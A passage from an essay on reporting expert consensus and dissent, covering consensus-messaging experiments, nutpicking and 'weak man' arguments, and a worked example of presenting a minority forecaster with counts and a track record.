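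The Polish groups were also small for detecting an effect of the size that other studies suggest. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, mostly on climate change and genetically modified food, found that a single message about a consensus raised perceptions of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12. The Polish groups had roughly 200 to 270 each, although measuring many participants both before and after the message will have partly made up for this.

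An earlier American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, found better attitudes to vaccination, but its sample was small and unrepresentative.

Another worry is that people resent having a consensus pushed at them, a reaction psychologists call *reactance*. Czarnek and Kossowska found some sign of it but no evidence that it made the message less effective. Rode (2022) sensibly points out that reactance matters only insofar as it affects people's eventual attitudes.

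Dan Kahan doubts that laboratory results carry over to ordinary life, where people also hear competing messages and interpret what they hear to suit the group they belong to. The Czech study partly addresses this doubt, because its participants were exposed to government campaigns and rival claims for nine months. But they first saw the charts in a survey they had agreed to take, whereas newspaper readers can skip a chart.

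A commentator needs only the more modest result, that telling readers how many experts hold each view reliably improves their idea of what the experts think. Readers can then decide for themselves whether to agree with the experts.

### Nutpicking and weak men

Some commentators make a standout prominent on purpose. *Nutpicking*, a term the American blogger Kevin Drum popularised in 2006, means finding the silliest or nastiest person on the other side and presenting them as typical. Comment sections make this easy. Donois, Goodings and colleagues (2025), in *Contested science communication*, collected 84 newspaper articles on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, with 25,121 comments in total, or about 300 each. If one comment in a hundred is outrageous, an average article has a 95% chance of having at least one, so a columnist who quotes it has shown only that the article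 had many readers.

Scott Alexander describes the same trick played with arguments, the *weak man*, in his essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014). A straw man is a bad argument that nobody holds, while a weak man is a bad argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold. An opponent makes it famous because it is easy to beat, and the victim can't complain of misquotation because the quotation is accurate.

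Alexander begins with a quarrel on Tumblr. One user attacked people who casually diagnose themselves with autism, and another, who had diagnosed herself after a lot of research, took offence. The attack didn't strictly apply to her, but Alexander thinks she was right to worry, because repeated attacks on the worst members of a category lower the reputation of everybody in it, whatever qualifications the attacker includes. The experiment with the "atypical" welfare recipient supports his view.

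Refuting a weak man is also poor evidence against the view. Like the friend who searches a whole magazine for a dissenter, an opponent who looks through enough defenders will find a bad argument whether the view is true or false. Finding that the best argument anyone has made for the view is bad would be much stronger evidence.

Quoting the extreme member can still be fair. If that person leads the organisation or writes its policy, their views matter more than a headcount suggests. A bad argument that most people on one side use also deserves an answer, as long as the commentator says it is the common argument and not the best one.

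### What to put in the article

Suppose a commentator wants to interview one of the three who expect a crash. A note like this would cover most of what readers need:

> In our January survey of 100 economic commentators, 97 expected no crash this year and three expected one. We interviewed one of the three because we wanted to hear the case for a crash. She has predicted a crash in four of the past ten years, and a crash came in one of those four.

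The commentator's first sentence gives the count as numbers of people, because exact figures work better than "most economists" and natural frequencies are easier to reason with. It also includes who did the counting and when. A picture, such as a grid of a hundred dots with three in red, may help readers remember the count, but people overestimate the proportion of rare dots, so the figures should stay next to it.

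The second sentence explains why this person is in the paper. Koehler's participants knew how he had chosen the comments, and the comments still affected them, so this explanation isn't enough on its own. But it takes only a sentence, and the experiments on fund advertisements suggest that it works best when it includes the number of people the writer could have chosen from.

The third sentence gives her record, including the false alarms, so readers can judge how much weight to give her forecast. Even if she would call every crash, she raised an alarm in three of the nine quiet years, so her forecast is at most three times as likely before a crash as before a quiet year. If crashes happen in 3% of years, her forecast raises the chance of one this year to at most about 8%. If the sentence left out the false alarms, readers would know only that she had called the last crash.

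Quoting people in proportion, as Zillmann's most accurate version did with farms, is harder when the split is 97 to 3, because each dissenting quotation would need 32 orthodox ones. Quoting only typical members also has a drawback. In the third film experiment, Koehler showed some people two middling reviews instead of the best and the worst. They thought the critics agreed more than did people who had seen only the tally.

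### When proportion hides someone who is right

A newspaper that printed columns in proportion to the views of the hundred would give an accurate picture of the profession, but many of its readers would never learn that anyone expected a crash. Someone who read 20 of the hundred columns at random would have a 51% chance of missing all three dissenters and getting no warning if the crash came.

The Czech charts raise the same difficulty. They moved people towards what doctors believed, and would presumably have done so just as well if the doctors had been mistaken. A count is only as good a guide to the truth as the thinking behind it, so a commentator who knows that the 97 share their sources should say so beside the count. "Ninety-seven of 100, most of them relying on the same five forecasts" is more honest than "97 of 100".

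A commentator can give a dissenter plenty of space and still make clear how few experts agree. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* quotes Imundo and Rapp as saying that a strong statement of the evidence can keep a consensus from looking controversial while still letting fringe voices be heard. For example, a dissenter can have a whole page to make the best case for a crash, provided that the page says only three experts expect one.

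Commentators should also repeat the count later. If three dissenters in January have become six by June, and they haven't just been persuaded by reading each other, the increase is worth reporting.
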